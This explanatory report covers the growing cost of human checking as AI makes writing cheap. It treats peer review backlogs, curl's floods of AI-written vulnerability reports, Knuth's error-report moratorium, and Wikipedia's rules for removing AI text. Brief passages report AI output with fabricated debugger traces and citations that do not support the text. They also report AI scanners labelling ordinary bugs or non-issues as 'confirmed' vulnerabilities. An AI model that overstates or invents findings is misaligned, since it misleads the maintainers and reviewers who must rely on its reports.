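Brandolini's claim is wrong for a research paper written in the traditional way. Three reviews at three hours each take nine hours, while the paper probably took months to write. Reviewers had time to read everything because writing was so slow. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that the effort of writing also worked as a rough filter, since few people would spend months on a paper they didn't take seriously. The software researcher Martin Monperrus points out that AI can now draft a whole paper,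 including figures and citations, in minutes. If the review still takes nine hours, the ratio of checking time to writing time goes from far below one to far above ten.

Reviewers don't check a paper completely in those nine hours. They also judge whether it is new and important, and in the *BMJ* trial they found only about 30% of the major planted errors.

### When the backlog grows

A ratio can't tell anybody whether experts are keeping up. For that one needs the number of items arriving and the hours available. A backlog grows whenever

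items arriving per week × hours per item > expert hours available per week

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses this condition in a mathematical model of an office where AI drafts wait for human review, and Ma applies it to science as a whole. Delays grow even before reviewers reach full capacity. If items arrive at random, the average wait is proportional to load ÷ (1 − load), where load is the share of available hours in use. That expression equals 1 at a load of 50%, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. A team that is busy 95% of the time still keeps up, but its items wait about 19 times as long as they would at 50% load.

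The hours available for checking depend on how many experts are willing to do it, as well as how many there are. Silverchair, a publishing-technology company, reports that the worldwide pool of journal reviewers grew by 54% between 2018 and 2025. Over about the same period, the number of invitations an editor must send to get one review nearly doubled, to 4.5, as more experts declined.

One way to avoid a backlog is to check each item less. ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 submissions and 76,139 reviews for its 2026 meeting, or 3.9 reviews per paper. By early November, papers submitted for the 2027 meeting had 3.1 reviews each, because submissions had roughly doubled while reviews had risen by 64%. Arbuzov and colleagues calculate that returning to 3.9 reviews per paper would take about 50 more working years of reviewing. They could not test whether AI caused the surge in submissions, although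 ICLR's organisers believe it contributed.

Checking less lets more errors through. For items that someone does check,

errors that get through = volume × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a fact-checking desk has 100 hours a week, needs half an hour per item and catches 60% of the errors in what it checks. At first, 150 items arrive each week and 20% contain an error. Then better and cheaper AI cuts the error rate to 5% and raises the volume tenfold. (All of these numbers are invented.)

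| | Before | After, with enough staff to check everything | After, with the same staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items per week | 150 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Items with an error | 30 | 75 | 75 |
| Hours needed to check everything | 75 | 750 | 750 |
| Hours available | 100 | 750 | 100 |
| Items checked | 150 | 1,500 | 200 |
| Errors caught | 18 | 45 | 6 |
| Errors that get through | 12 | 30 | 69 |

Each item is now a quarter as likely to be wrong, but nearly six times as many errors get through. The last column applies if the desk releases whatever it has no time to check. If it holds those items back, only four errors a week get through, but the backlog grows by 1,300 items a week.

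The backlog condition doesn't depend on the error rate. If volume had risen only fourfold, the fourfold drop in the error rate would have offset it, and a fully staffed desk would have let through the same 12 errors as before, but it would have needed 300 hours instead of 75. More accurate AI reduces the hours needed only if checkers know which items are safe to skip.

Catching each error also takes longer as errors become rarer, because checkers read more correct items for each error they find. In the example, the desk's time per caught error rises from about four hours to almost 17. A manager looking at those figures might reasonably cut the checking budget, even though more errors than ever are getting through.

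The example probably flatters the desk by keeping the catch rate at 60%. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' mammogram study missed more cancers when cancers were rare, and Bartolucci and Vivo give a reason why overloaded reviewers would check less even without any lapse of attention. Every minute spent on one draft delays all the others in the queue. In their model, a reviewer who weighs that delay against the damage an error would do should check a draft only if its chance of containing an error exceeds

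cost of a minute's delay to the queue ÷ (damage from an error × the reviewer's skill at finding errors)

A busier queue raises this threshold. When risky drafts became more common in one of Bartolucci and Vivo's simulations, the threshold for checking rose from an 11% chance of error to 33%, so the reviewer let more doubtful drafts through unchecked. The result is plausible, but it describes an ideal reviewer in a model, and Bartolucci and Vivo did not test it on real reviewers.

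Good triage helps the desk catch more errors. Suppose it spends 50 hours skimming all 1,500 items, at two minutes each, and the other 50 hours fully checking the 100 most suspicious. If those 100 contain 60% of the errors, the desk catches 27 errors instead of 6, and 48 get through instead of 69.

Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a similar scheme for NeurIPS in which an AI system rejects the weakest fifth of papers, authors rank short summaries of the rest, and reviewers read only the top 300 of every 1,000 in full. Simulated expert time fell from 6 hours per submission to 3.4. The simulation assumes that people judge a summary about as reliably as a full paper. That assumption is generous for catching errors because, as they acknowledge, an unsound paper can have an excellent summary.

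### Who pays for the check

The person who saves time by using AI often leaves the checking to someone who never agreed to do it, such as a judge, a teacher, a journal reviewer or a colleague. *AI Debt* (2026) compares unchecked AI output to technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts in code that someone will have to repair later.

In the survey for *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 office workers, or 18.9% of respondents, also described AI as moving work to the recipient without eliminating it. One complained about colleagues who send AI text with a note asking the reader to verify it: "it's as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!"

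In *Like drinking from a firehose*, Tate and Yang describe companies where someone with no knowledge of a subject generates a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and an expert then spends hours correcting it. They say a report's author used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, but now the reviewer does about 80%.

Reviewing can take up a larger share of the total time without taking longer. If writing a report once took 80 hours and reviewing it took 20, and AI cuts the writing to 5 hours, reviewing rises from 20% to 80% of the total but still takes 20 hours. Reviewers are worse off if each report needs more correction or if more reports arrive. Tate and Yang report both, but they rely on a panel discussion and conversations with organisations rather than measurements.

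*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of employees at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. Some 55% said they had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week (299 employees answered this question). The share was 73% among team leads and 50% among other staff. Technical staff who used AI coding agents reported saving a median of 10 hours a week.

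On those numbers, AI saves its users several times as much time as it takes from their colleagues, which is a more optimistic result than *AI Debt* suggests. It may be too optimistic, because both figures are people's own estimates, and Agarwal and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which developers took 19% longer with AI tools while believing they were faster. The two questions also went to different groups of employees, and an hour of a team lead's time is usually harder to replace. JetBrains staff also share an employer, so a colleague who sends bad work hears about it and has much more to lose than a stranger who submits a paper to a conference.

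Whether an organisation gains overall depends on the total human time per item. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, using AI reduces that total only if

review time + (chance that an error escapes × time to repair it) < time to do the job by hand

In one of their examples, a job takes an hour by hand. With AI it takes half an hour of review, and 15% of jobs come back later for repairs that average about 2.3 hours. The average total is 0.85 hours per job, 15% less than by hand. But jobs wait longer than under the manual system unless the staff were already busy more than about 76% of the time, because an occasional long repair delays the jobs behind it.

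Outside a single organisation, many people can also repeat the same check. Ma notes that every reader who wants to know whether a paper is sound has to work through its argument again. If 300 readers each spend 20 minutes on the same doubtful claim, that takes 100 hours in total, and most of them will never hear what the others found.

Fahn and Li, who write about organisations and incentives, argue that companies do too little checking because they reward visible output such as reports and slides, while a mistake caught in time leaves nothing to show. Sometimes the producer does pay for its errors. In October 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a 237-page government report, but only after someone else had checked it and found apparent AI errors, including invented references.

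Conferences are trying to shift some of the reviewing burden back to authors. For its 2027 meeting, ICLR limited each author to 20 papers, only one of which could have no author qualified to review for the conference. About a fifth of the previous year's submissions had no qualified author, so they added reviewing work without adding a reviewer. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate from their simulation that the one-paper rule would reduce reviewing hours by only about 4%. The 20-paper limit affects almost nobody, since fewer than 0.2% of authors had submitted more than that the year before.

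### Which claims are cheap to check

Some claims take much less work to check than to produce. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on training AI, gives the example of a sudoku, which can take an hour to solve and a few moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. At the other extreme, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in five seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

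*Managing Verification Debt* (2026) adds that the length of a text is a poor guide to the effort of checking it, which depends on how new the claim is, what evidence exists, how much the checker knows and what would happen if the claim were wrong. A single sentence can take more effort to check than a chapter. The table below sorts common kinds of claim from least to most effort to check. The times are rough guesses for someone who knows the field and are meant only to show the order.

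| Claim | What settles it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| This paper or court case exists | Looking it up | Seconds to minutes |
| The source supports the sentence that cites it | Reading the source | Minutes to an hour |
| This program does what its author claims | Running it, if good tests exist; otherwise studying the code | Seconds to days |
| This analysis gives the stated result | Getting the data and repeating the work | Hours to weeks |
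| Research as a whole supports this conclusion | Finding and comparing the relevant studies | Weeks to months |
| This untested treatment works | A new experiment | Months to years |

Within a row, the effort of checking also depends on whether the claim is true. One successful search proves that a paper exists. If the reference is invented, the search fails, and a careful checker has to try other spellings and databases before concluding that the paper doesn't exist. Sweeping claims are easier to refute than to confirm. A single counterexample disproves "No study has ever found X", but confirming it means searching everything.

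Quick checks are useful for triage, because a report with three invented references probably has other problems. But they can't settle the claims that take more work to check. Fahn and Li acknowledge that the Deloitte report's broad conclusions may have been defensible despite its references, and a report whose references are all real can still be wrong about what they show.

Preparation can make a claim quicker to check. A maths teacher with an answer key marks in seconds what would otherwise take minutes, and a programmer who already has thorough tests can check new code without reading every line. Formal proofs are the extreme case, since a proof checker can verify each step automatically once someone has written the proof in code. For ordinary research, Ma proposes a less formal "blueprint" in which authors list their claims, evidence and assumptions and mark which supports which. Authors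 would do this work once, and every later checker would save time. Ma has built a prototype, but the idea depends on authors listing their assumptions honestly, which those with weak arguments have little reason to do.

### What falling AI prices change

Cheaper AI can raise the ratio of checking cost to generating cost even while it makes checking cheaper. Suppose the price of running language models falls tenfold and the price of web search stays the same. Based on VEX-Bench's averages, writing an article would then cost 0.145 cents instead of 1.45, and checking it would cost about 12 cents instead of 18. The ratio would rise from about 12 to 83. If search prices also fell tenfold, the ratio wouldn't change.

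When a person does the checking, the ratio of checking cost to generating cost rises as AI prices fall, because an hour of expert time costs the same as before. Economists call the general problem cost disease. Things that need a fixed amount of human labour, such as live classical concerts, become more expensive relative to everything else. Aczel and colleagues expected this to happen to peer review well before chatbots could write papers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models a whole economy in which the cost of automating work falls exponentially while human time limits how much of the result anyone can verify. The model assumes that limit, so it can't show how much checking will continue to need people.

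A rising ratio of checking cost to generating cost doesn't by itself add to anyone's workload. At 1.45 cents an article, price hardly stopped people from generating more. A fall to a seventh of a cent would make little difference to someone writing one report, though it could matter more to someone running a program that sends out thousands. Cheaper generation affects experts by increasing the volume they have to check, and at a conference or journal that volume also depends on submission rules and how much authors care about their reputations.

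AI could also relieve experts by doing some of the checks. Ma doubts that better models will be enough, partly because careless or dishonest authors can keep using bad ones and partly because someone has to check each item separately, however good the checking tools become. But price is no longer much of an obstacle. At VEX-Bench's average cost, automated checks on all 1,500 of the imaginary desk's weekly items would cost about $270. The desk could keep up if the tool settled 1,300 of them reliably enough that nobody had to recheck them, and if the other 200 still took half an hour each. Those 200 would probably take longer, because an agent that can only search the web would tend to leave the claims that need a specialist.

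## What happened when AI-written reports flooded software maintainers?

The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, have had two floods of AI-written reports of flaws in their code. Most reports in the first flood, in 2025, were wrong. The second flood began in March 2026. Most of its reports describe real mistakes in the code, and the maintainers have found this flood harder to cope with.

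Phones, cars, televisions and game consoles run curl, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has up to thirty billion installations. Stenberg works on curl full time and has documented both floods in a weekly email, *Daniel's week*, and in blog posts such as *The end of the curl bug-bounty* and *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Most of the figures are therefore his own counts, though outsiders can check many of them because the team tries to publish reports after closing them.

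### What a report takes

Unlike an ordinary bug, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, for example to crash a program or take over a device. For years, people who thought they had found a vulnerability in curl reported it privately through HackerOne, a website that many software projects use for this, and a team of seven experienced maintainers assessed each report.

The team has to work out what the reporter means, study the code and the technical standards behind it, and try to reproduce the failure. Then it decides whether the behaviour is a bug, whether an attacker could exploit it, and how severe the damage would be. Reporters usually rate the severity higher than the team does, so agreeing on it can take a long argument. Stenberg (2025) says in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that the assessment takes anywhere from hours to several days. A confirmed vulnerability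 then needs a fix, a search through old versions to find when the flaw first appeared, and a public advisory with a number in the CVE list, an international catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

In July 2025 Stenberg estimated that a report took three or four people half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of expert time in total. Some of those people had only about three hours a week for curl, so a single bad report could use up a volunteer's curl time for the week.

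Wrong reports were common long before AI wrote them. Of the 477 reports that arrived between April 2019 and late 2024, 73 (15%) described vulnerabilities, 92 (19%) ordinary bugs and 311 (65%) neither. The team could usually dismiss the worst ones in minutes. Long, well-presented reports that turned out to be wrong took the team far more time, but they also used to take a lot of work to write.

### The false reports of 2025

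Language models removed most of that work. By early July 2025, only about 5% of the year's reports had turned out to be vulnerabilities, and Stenberg recognised about 20% as AI slop. Many of the others were also poor, and he suspected that AI had misled their senders too, but he couldn't be sure. The 5% therefore doesn't measure how often AI-written reports were right.

*HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025), a report from May 2025, described how a malicious server could corrupt curl's memory using HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that web browsers use to fetch pages. The report had nearly everything a maintainer would normally want as evidence: instructions for setting up the server, attack code, output from a debugger (a tool for examining a program while it runs) showing the moment of the crash, and a rule for detecting the attack on a network.

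Stenberg explained what was wrong with the report in a conference talk that Brockmeier (2026) describes in *Open source security in spite of AI*. The function in which curl supposedly crashed does not exist in curl, and the debugger output was made up. Searching the code for a function's name takes seconds, but the report had so many details that a reader had no reason to check that one first. Debugger output had also been good evidence in the past, because someone normally had to run the program to get it. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on the report.

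The team tried several ways to discourage such reports. It asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. It banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. HackerOne lowers a person's reputation score when a report fails, but that doesn't deter someone who has just joined. Public shaming helped a little. Stenberg considered charging a fee for each report but decided against it, partly because handling international payments would create more work and partly because a fee could deter people with real findings.

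Since 2019, curl had run a bug bounty that paid outsiders for finding vulnerabilities, with rewards of up to $10,000 for a critical flaw. Reporters had earned more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. But the share of reports that the team confirmed had fallen from over 15% to below 5%, and the team ended the bounty on 31 January 2026. It also moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, which hosts curl's code.

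### The accurate reports of 2026

According to *Daniel's week* of 27 February 2026, only eight reports arrived on GitHub during the month, and one of them was a real vulnerability. However, GitHub's reporting system lacked features that the team needed, such as a way to publish invalid reports. *curl security moves again* (2026) announced a return to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. New reports arrived immediately, and over the next few weeks they proved much better than the old ones.

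| When | Reports arriving | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | Fewer than 2 a week | 15% |
| January to early July 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| September 2025 | 3 to 4 a week | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | 8 in the month | 1 |
| April 2026 | About 8 a week | 15–16% |
| Mid-October 2026 | About 10 a day | 8 in about a week |
| Week to 21 November 2026 | 8 | None |

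Fabricated reports had almost disappeared. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says that the newer reports are typically accurate but far too long, and that AI had some part in all of the hundreds from the previous few months. Many included a working demonstration of the problem, which used to be among the hardest things for a reporter to produce.

Better reports meant more work for the curl team. In 2025, at roughly four reports a week and a confirmation rate of 5%, it would have confirmed a vulnerability about every five weeks. By April 2026 it was confirming more than one a week, and each needed a fix and an advisory. Stenberg notes in his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that reports that are probably right also take longer to assess, because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. Fixing a confirmed problem is usually quick, he adds, so the slow step is establishing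 whether a claim is true.

Mistaken reports kept arriving after the fabricated ones stopped. During 2026, about 43% of reports described ordinary bugs. If 15–16% described vulnerabilities, about 41% described neither, compared with 65% before 2025. But at April's rate, 41% is between three and four reports a week, while the old 65% was about one. The team was therefore getting roughly three times as many reports with no real problem as in the years before the first flood, even though reports were much more accurate on average. This estimate is rough because the percentages cover slightly different months and may count duplicates differently.

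By late May, when curl's developers held the annual meeting described in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on the reports. He already worked at least 50 hours a week, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

The curl team then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. Maintainers caught up on features and took holidays, and Stenberg (2026) thought the pause was possibly their best decision in a long while. He knew of no harm to users but said it was too early to be sure. A pause like this gives experts a rest, but the unreported flaws remain in the software.

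On 14 October the team released a new version of curl and published 24 vulnerabilities with it, *Daniel's week* of 16 October 2026 reports. Stenberg sat down that weekend to catch up on the remaining reports, but about ten new ones arrived that day and each day after, according to *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026, and he spent most of the week sorting them.

This led the curl team to stop assessing most vulnerabilities in private, which it had done so that attackers wouldn't learn about a flaw before users had a fix. From 26 October, it asked people to report anything of low or medium severity on GitHub, where everyone can read it. More than 90% of reports in recent years had been below high severity. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) acknowledges that attackers get slightly more time to exploit these flaws and that each report takes as much work as before,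 but he hoped more people would share that work.

The team had also discussed dismissing every low-severity report. It can't, because a reporter can appeal to the organisation that runs the CVE list, and someone else will then list the vulnerability. Instead, the team has started to raise the threshold for calling a problem a vulnerability.

Curl did get more help. *Daniel's week* of 21 November 2026 reports that more than 200 people had contributed code that year, a record, and that five newcomers had each contributed at least ten changes. But Stenberg now spends more of his time reviewing contributors' code. In January he said proposed code changes weren't a problem, because about 200 automated checks filtered out the bad ones before anyone reviewed them. By October he was seeing many AI-assisted changes of uneven quality, some from people who apparently didn't understand them, and the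 team limited each contributor to two open proposals.

### Forty-five claims in one email

In late October curl joined OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans important free software for vulnerabilities. On 5 November the team received an automated email that listed 45 of them. The maintainers checked each one, and *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives their verdicts.

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
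|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Of the scanner's 45 findings, 41 (91%) identified a real problem. But the email described all 45 as vulnerabilities, and only five met the maintainers' standards for that label. The maintainers had recently raised those standards, so some of the other 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

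The scanner's one completely wrong finding recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. A maintainer who had come to trust the scanner after forty-odd reasonable findings could have accepted that change. Automation bias does the most damage in this situation. The maintainers were checking every finding, and they caught the error.

An earlier scan had produced a similar result on a smaller scale. In May, somebody with access to Anthropic's Mythos model ran it on curl and sent the team a report of five vulnerabilities that the model itself had labelled "confirmed". After several hours of work, the maintainers concluded that only one was a vulnerability. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug.

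Such scans are worth checking even though most of the vulnerabilities they report are not real. A researcher at Anthropic using OSS-Scanner had also found the most serious flaw in the October release, the first of high severity since 2023. Under rare conditions, the flaw let a malicious server run its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file. In his account of the flaw, on the same blog as *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg praises both the report and the accompanying demonstration. That discovery was one reason the team signed up for regular scans.

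Two weeks after the email of 45 findings, 11 of the bugs in it still had no fix, and the team hadn't looked at another 23 that the scanner had listed as ordinary. Stenberg wondered whether the scans were worth continuing if they kept producing such trivial problems, most of which no user had ever run into. Another 25 findings arrived in early December, shortly before a release. The team put them off until after the release, according to *Daniel's week* of 5 December 2026. The team also had 19 vulnerabilities to publish with that release.

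Companies face the same difficulty when they scan their own code. Stenberg's slides quote an example from the security company Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having security engineers review the findings would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not including any fixes. That estimate allows half an hour per finding, which is less than curl's reviews tend to take.

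### Why the false reports stopped

The number of vulnerability reports to curl fell in February 2026, after the team had stopped paying for them and moved to GitHub at the same time. The move probably explains more of the fall than the loss of a financial incentive to invent vulnerabilities. *Daniel's week* of 12 February 2026 mentions that AI slop had already turned up on GitHub, and when HackerOne reopened, reports came back even though curl still wasn't paying for them. In August 2025, Stenberg had told curl developers that he doubted dropping the money would change much.

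Other projects' experience also suggests that money wasn't the main cause. The programming projects Ruby, Node and Rails paid bounties throughout 2025, and their report numbers stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose sharply. At Stenberg's talk in February, someone from a project that had never offered a bounty said its security reports had increased by 600%. Money may still have made curl's flood of reports worse.

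Better AI tools are a more convincing explanation for the change in quality. In April 2026 Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether others were seeing more and better reports, and people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Git, Python and the Linux kernel, said yes. It is very unlikely that all of these projects had just ended a bounty. The poll was informal, and maintainers with nothing unusual to report had little reason to answer, so it can't show how common the change was. But Ruby was among the 27, which suggests that accurate reports reached at least one project that had received few false ones.

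Software companies saw a similar increase in real flaws. According to Stenberg's slides, in spring 2026 Google fixed 127 security flaws in its Chrome browser, up from 30, and Apple fixed at least 52 in its products, up from 20. Those companies can pay more engineers to handle the increase, while a free software project typically has one maintainer.

Different people may also be sending the reports now. The end of the bounty may have driven away people who pasted in a chatbot's first answer, and better tools may have attracted skilled security researchers at the same time. The curl data can't separate this explanation from better tools, because both would produce the same rise in quality. Someone could test it using the reports curl has published. Better tools would be the likelier cause if the accounts that sent fabrications in 2025 were sending good reports a year later, and a change of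 reporters would be likelier if those accounts had gone quiet.

Whatever the explanation, the maintainers' workload grew as the reports became more accurate, much like that of the imaginary fact-checking desk.

### Donald Knuth's pause

Accurate reports can also be useless if someone else has already sent them. Stenberg has noticed very detailed duplicates among curl's reports. Duplicates became most of the workload for Donald Knuth, the computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*.

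Knuth has invited readers to report errors in his books for more than fifty years. The first person to find an error has traditionally earned $2.56, or 256 cents, which Knuth calls a hexadecimal dollar (Newsroom America, *THE CAT ANOMALY #7*, 2026). In *Moratorium* (2026), a notice on his Stanford website, Knuth announced that he would not look at any report sent after 25 November 2026 until he had posted an updated list of known errors for the book concerned. He wrote that language models had made his readers so productive that reports were arriving much faster than he could read them.

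Knuth looked at a random sample of the reported errors and found that the "vast majority" of those from recent weeks repeated what other readers had already sent. He did not complain that the errors were imaginary. An updated list should help with the duplicates, since readers and their AI tools can check it before they write, but it won't reduce the number of new errors they find. Knuth also can't easily share the work the way curl's team did, because he insists on verifying every correction himself.

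Knuth used to worry about getting too few reports. *Recent News* (2026), another page on his website, still carries an appeal about some of the most technical exercises in his books. Nobody had reported a mistake in them, and he feared this was because nobody had checked them carefully enough. He asked readers to write to him even if they found an exercise entirely correct. On the same page, he thanks a reader who used Claude to find a serious bug in one of his old programs. In late November, the list of books for which he was accepting error reports was empty.

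## How do Wikipedia and other volunteer communities handle AI text?

Wikipedia's volunteers can now remove AI-written text without showing that any of it is wrong. Checking every source would take too long, so they use AI authorship as a proxy for error. Stack Overflow and AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where experts answer history questions, have made similar choices. This approach saves a great deal of checking, but it doesn't catch errors that people write themselves, and it sometimes removes accurate text or a person's own work.

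### Checking an article after it appears

Curl's maintainers decide what goes into their program, but almost anyone can change a Wikipedia article. Most changes appear immediately, and other volunteers look at them afterwards.

Some of those volunteers belong to WikiProject AI Cleanup, which started in 2023. According to 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*, its founders noticed unnatural prose in articles, reproduced the style with ChatGPT and found telltale catchphrases. Ellia Lebleu, one of the founders, told *IEEE Spectrum* in October 2026 that volunteers now also check the edit history and whether each source supports the text. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, summarises that interview and the group's volunteer guide.

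Under the guide, a volunteer starts with a sentence whose wording or formatting looks odd, then searches the source for the claim. If the claim isn't there, the volunteer checks the article's first version and the same editor's other recent additions. A tool called WikiBlame shows who added a passage. The guide advises talking to the editor first, and the group has a public noticeboard for cases too big for one person.

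An article about the beetle *Estola albosignata* shows how much work it can take to check one AI-written passage. The passage cited one source in German and one in French. Both existed, but neither was relevant, and the French one was about a different organism. Confirming that the sources existed would not have revealed the problem, so a volunteer had to get both and understand enough of each language to tell what they were about.

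### Real sources that don't support the text

Wiki Education, a non-profit that brings students and academics to Wikipedia, has the best data on how often AI text appears in Wikipedia articles. Its participants make up about 19% of all new active editors on the English edition. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how the organization ran all 3,078 articles its participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 178 of them, none from before ChatGPT's release. About half of Wiki Education's staff then spent a month of summer 2025 reviewing the flagged articles.

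Only 7% of the flagged articles had invented references, the problem the staff had expected to find. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning they cited real, relevant-looking sources for information those sources did not contain. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed.

That works out to about 12 articles with invented references and at least 119 that failed verification. A volunteer who only checked whether the sources existed would have passed more than a hundred faulty articles. Most of the edits that staff later reverted had looked acceptable at first.

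A sentence that fails verification may still be true, since a chatbot can get a fact right and attach the wrong source. Wikipedia treats the sentence as a fault either way, because readers need to be able to check its claims. But Wiki Education's figures don't show how many of the sentences were false. They also don't show how many of the failures were due to AI, because students cite sources carelessly without it too, and Wiki Education did not report how often the 2,900 unflagged articles failed the same check.

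Wiki Education concluded that verifying an AI-generated article would take its staff far longer than researching and writing one themselves. This is a stronger claim than Brandolini's remark about refuting bullshit, because it compares checking an article with writing one carefully by hand, rather than with generating one.

The findings come from articles written up to mid-2025, and models have improved since. Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales, told AFP in June 2026 that newer models hallucinate less but that the problem was still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (Wiki Education, 2026) describes a September 2026 panel where Wiki Education's chief technology officer, Sage Ross, said that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to link a particular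 claim to a particular source. An art historian on the panel had found a verification failure in every flagged text he had examined. These accounts come from experience, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2025 count with newer models.

### Who has to prove what

Deleting a Wikipedia article usually takes seven days of discussion, and whoever wants it deleted has to persuade other editors. That works when writing a bad article takes about as much effort as arguing against it. Between August 2025 and June 2026, the English Wikipedia's editors adopted several rules that reduced what someone has to show to remove AI text.

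| Rule | In force | What justifies removal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | Before AI | Agreement among editors after a week's discussion |
| Fast deletion | From August 2025 | Plain signs that nobody reviewed the page |
| Guideline on AI-written text | From March 2026 | AI wrote or rewrote the text |
| Presumptive removal | By June 2026 | The editor has a history of AI use, and the text fits the pattern |

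Speedy deletion lets a Wikipedia administrator, a volunteer with extra powers, delete a page without discussion. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the reasoning that quick generation of bogus content is a problem "if we don't have a way to delete it just as quickly". *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* lists the signs that qualify a page for deletion: text in which the chatbot addresses its user, implausible references that don't exist, and nonsensical citations. Any reasonable person who read the page before posting it would have removed these. One Wikipedia reviewer quoted in *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* described being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts" and expected the rule to save countless hours.

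The rule is narrow on purpose. A single bad citation isn't enough to delete a page, because a typing mistake or a dead link can look like an invented reference. Nor is a high score from an AI detector. The page's creator can object, and can ask for a review after deletion. But someone can avoid the rule by deleting the chatbot's greeting and checking that the references exist. In Wiki Education's sample, only 7% of the flagged articles had invented references. In August 2026 editors widened the rule to "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages" and added more technical signs, according to *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, *The Signpost*.

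The March 2026 guideline covers AI text that fast deletion missed. A short guideline from November 2025 had only barred editors from using language models to write new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). By March, editors felt "overwhelmed" by reports about AI, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, and they voted 44 to 2 to prohibit using language models to generate or rewrite any article text. Editors may still use AI to suggest improvements to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the AI adds no content of its own. They may also use it to translate articles from other languages under separate rules. Volunteers can remove AI text under this guideline without finding an error in it.

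Volunteers were also starting to deal with AI agents, programs that act on their own for long periods. Earlier that month, a suspected agent called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited others. Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" (*Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, 2026).

The exception for translation leaves some errors in place. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes an organisation called OKA whose paid translators pasted articles into chatbots. They were instructed to change content only after checking that the chatbot was correct, but somebody still has to compare the two language versions to know whether they checked.

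The guideline *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content* goes furthest. It lets volunteers undo an editor's additions without reviewing them, as long as the additions match the timing and pattern of edits that AI very likely wrote. It applies when administrators have blocked the editor for AI use, when the editor has stopped editing, when the editor admits to using AI and agrees to a clean-up, or when a noticeboard discussion approves the removal. If the editor was an article's only significant contributor, a volunteer can put a deletion notice on it. If the notice is still there after five days, an administrator confirms that the conditions apply and deletes the article. Anyone can restore the text after reviewing all of it, including the sources, but they then take responsibility for it.

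Suppose, with invented numbers, that an editor has added an AI-written passage to each of 50 articles, with six sources per passage, and that each source takes ten minutes to check. Checking every source would take 50 hours. Under presumptive removal, a volunteer can undo the additions in an hour or two. Anyone who wants five of the passages back spends five hours checking their 30 sources. The other 45 stay deleted without being checked, including anything in them that was true and useful.

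Volunteers still have to establish that an editor used AI, which can take a long discussion. But they do this once per editor rather than for every claim, so the rule saves the most time with editors who add the most text. It works less well against people who keep opening new accounts, as the curl team found when it banned people for false reports.

### Catching AI text before it is published

Volunteers have less to clean up if contributors never publish AI text. Since September 2026, the English Wikipedia's visual editor has warned people who paste in a long enough passage containing hidden information from a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. 林 explains that they can then remove the text or keep it and give a reason. The tool doesn't check whether the text is true, and it can't detect pasted AI text that no longer carries the hidden information.

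From autumn 2025, Wiki Education sent new edits almost immediately to Pangram, which detects AI text from the writing itself, and emailed participants whose text looked AI-generated. Most of the 1,406 alerts that half-year concerned exercises and drafts, while 314 concerned live articles. Based on earlier terms, Wiki Education had expected about 25% of participants to add AI text to articles, but Pangram detected it from only 5%. Staff, instructors, other editors and some of the participants themselves removed that text.

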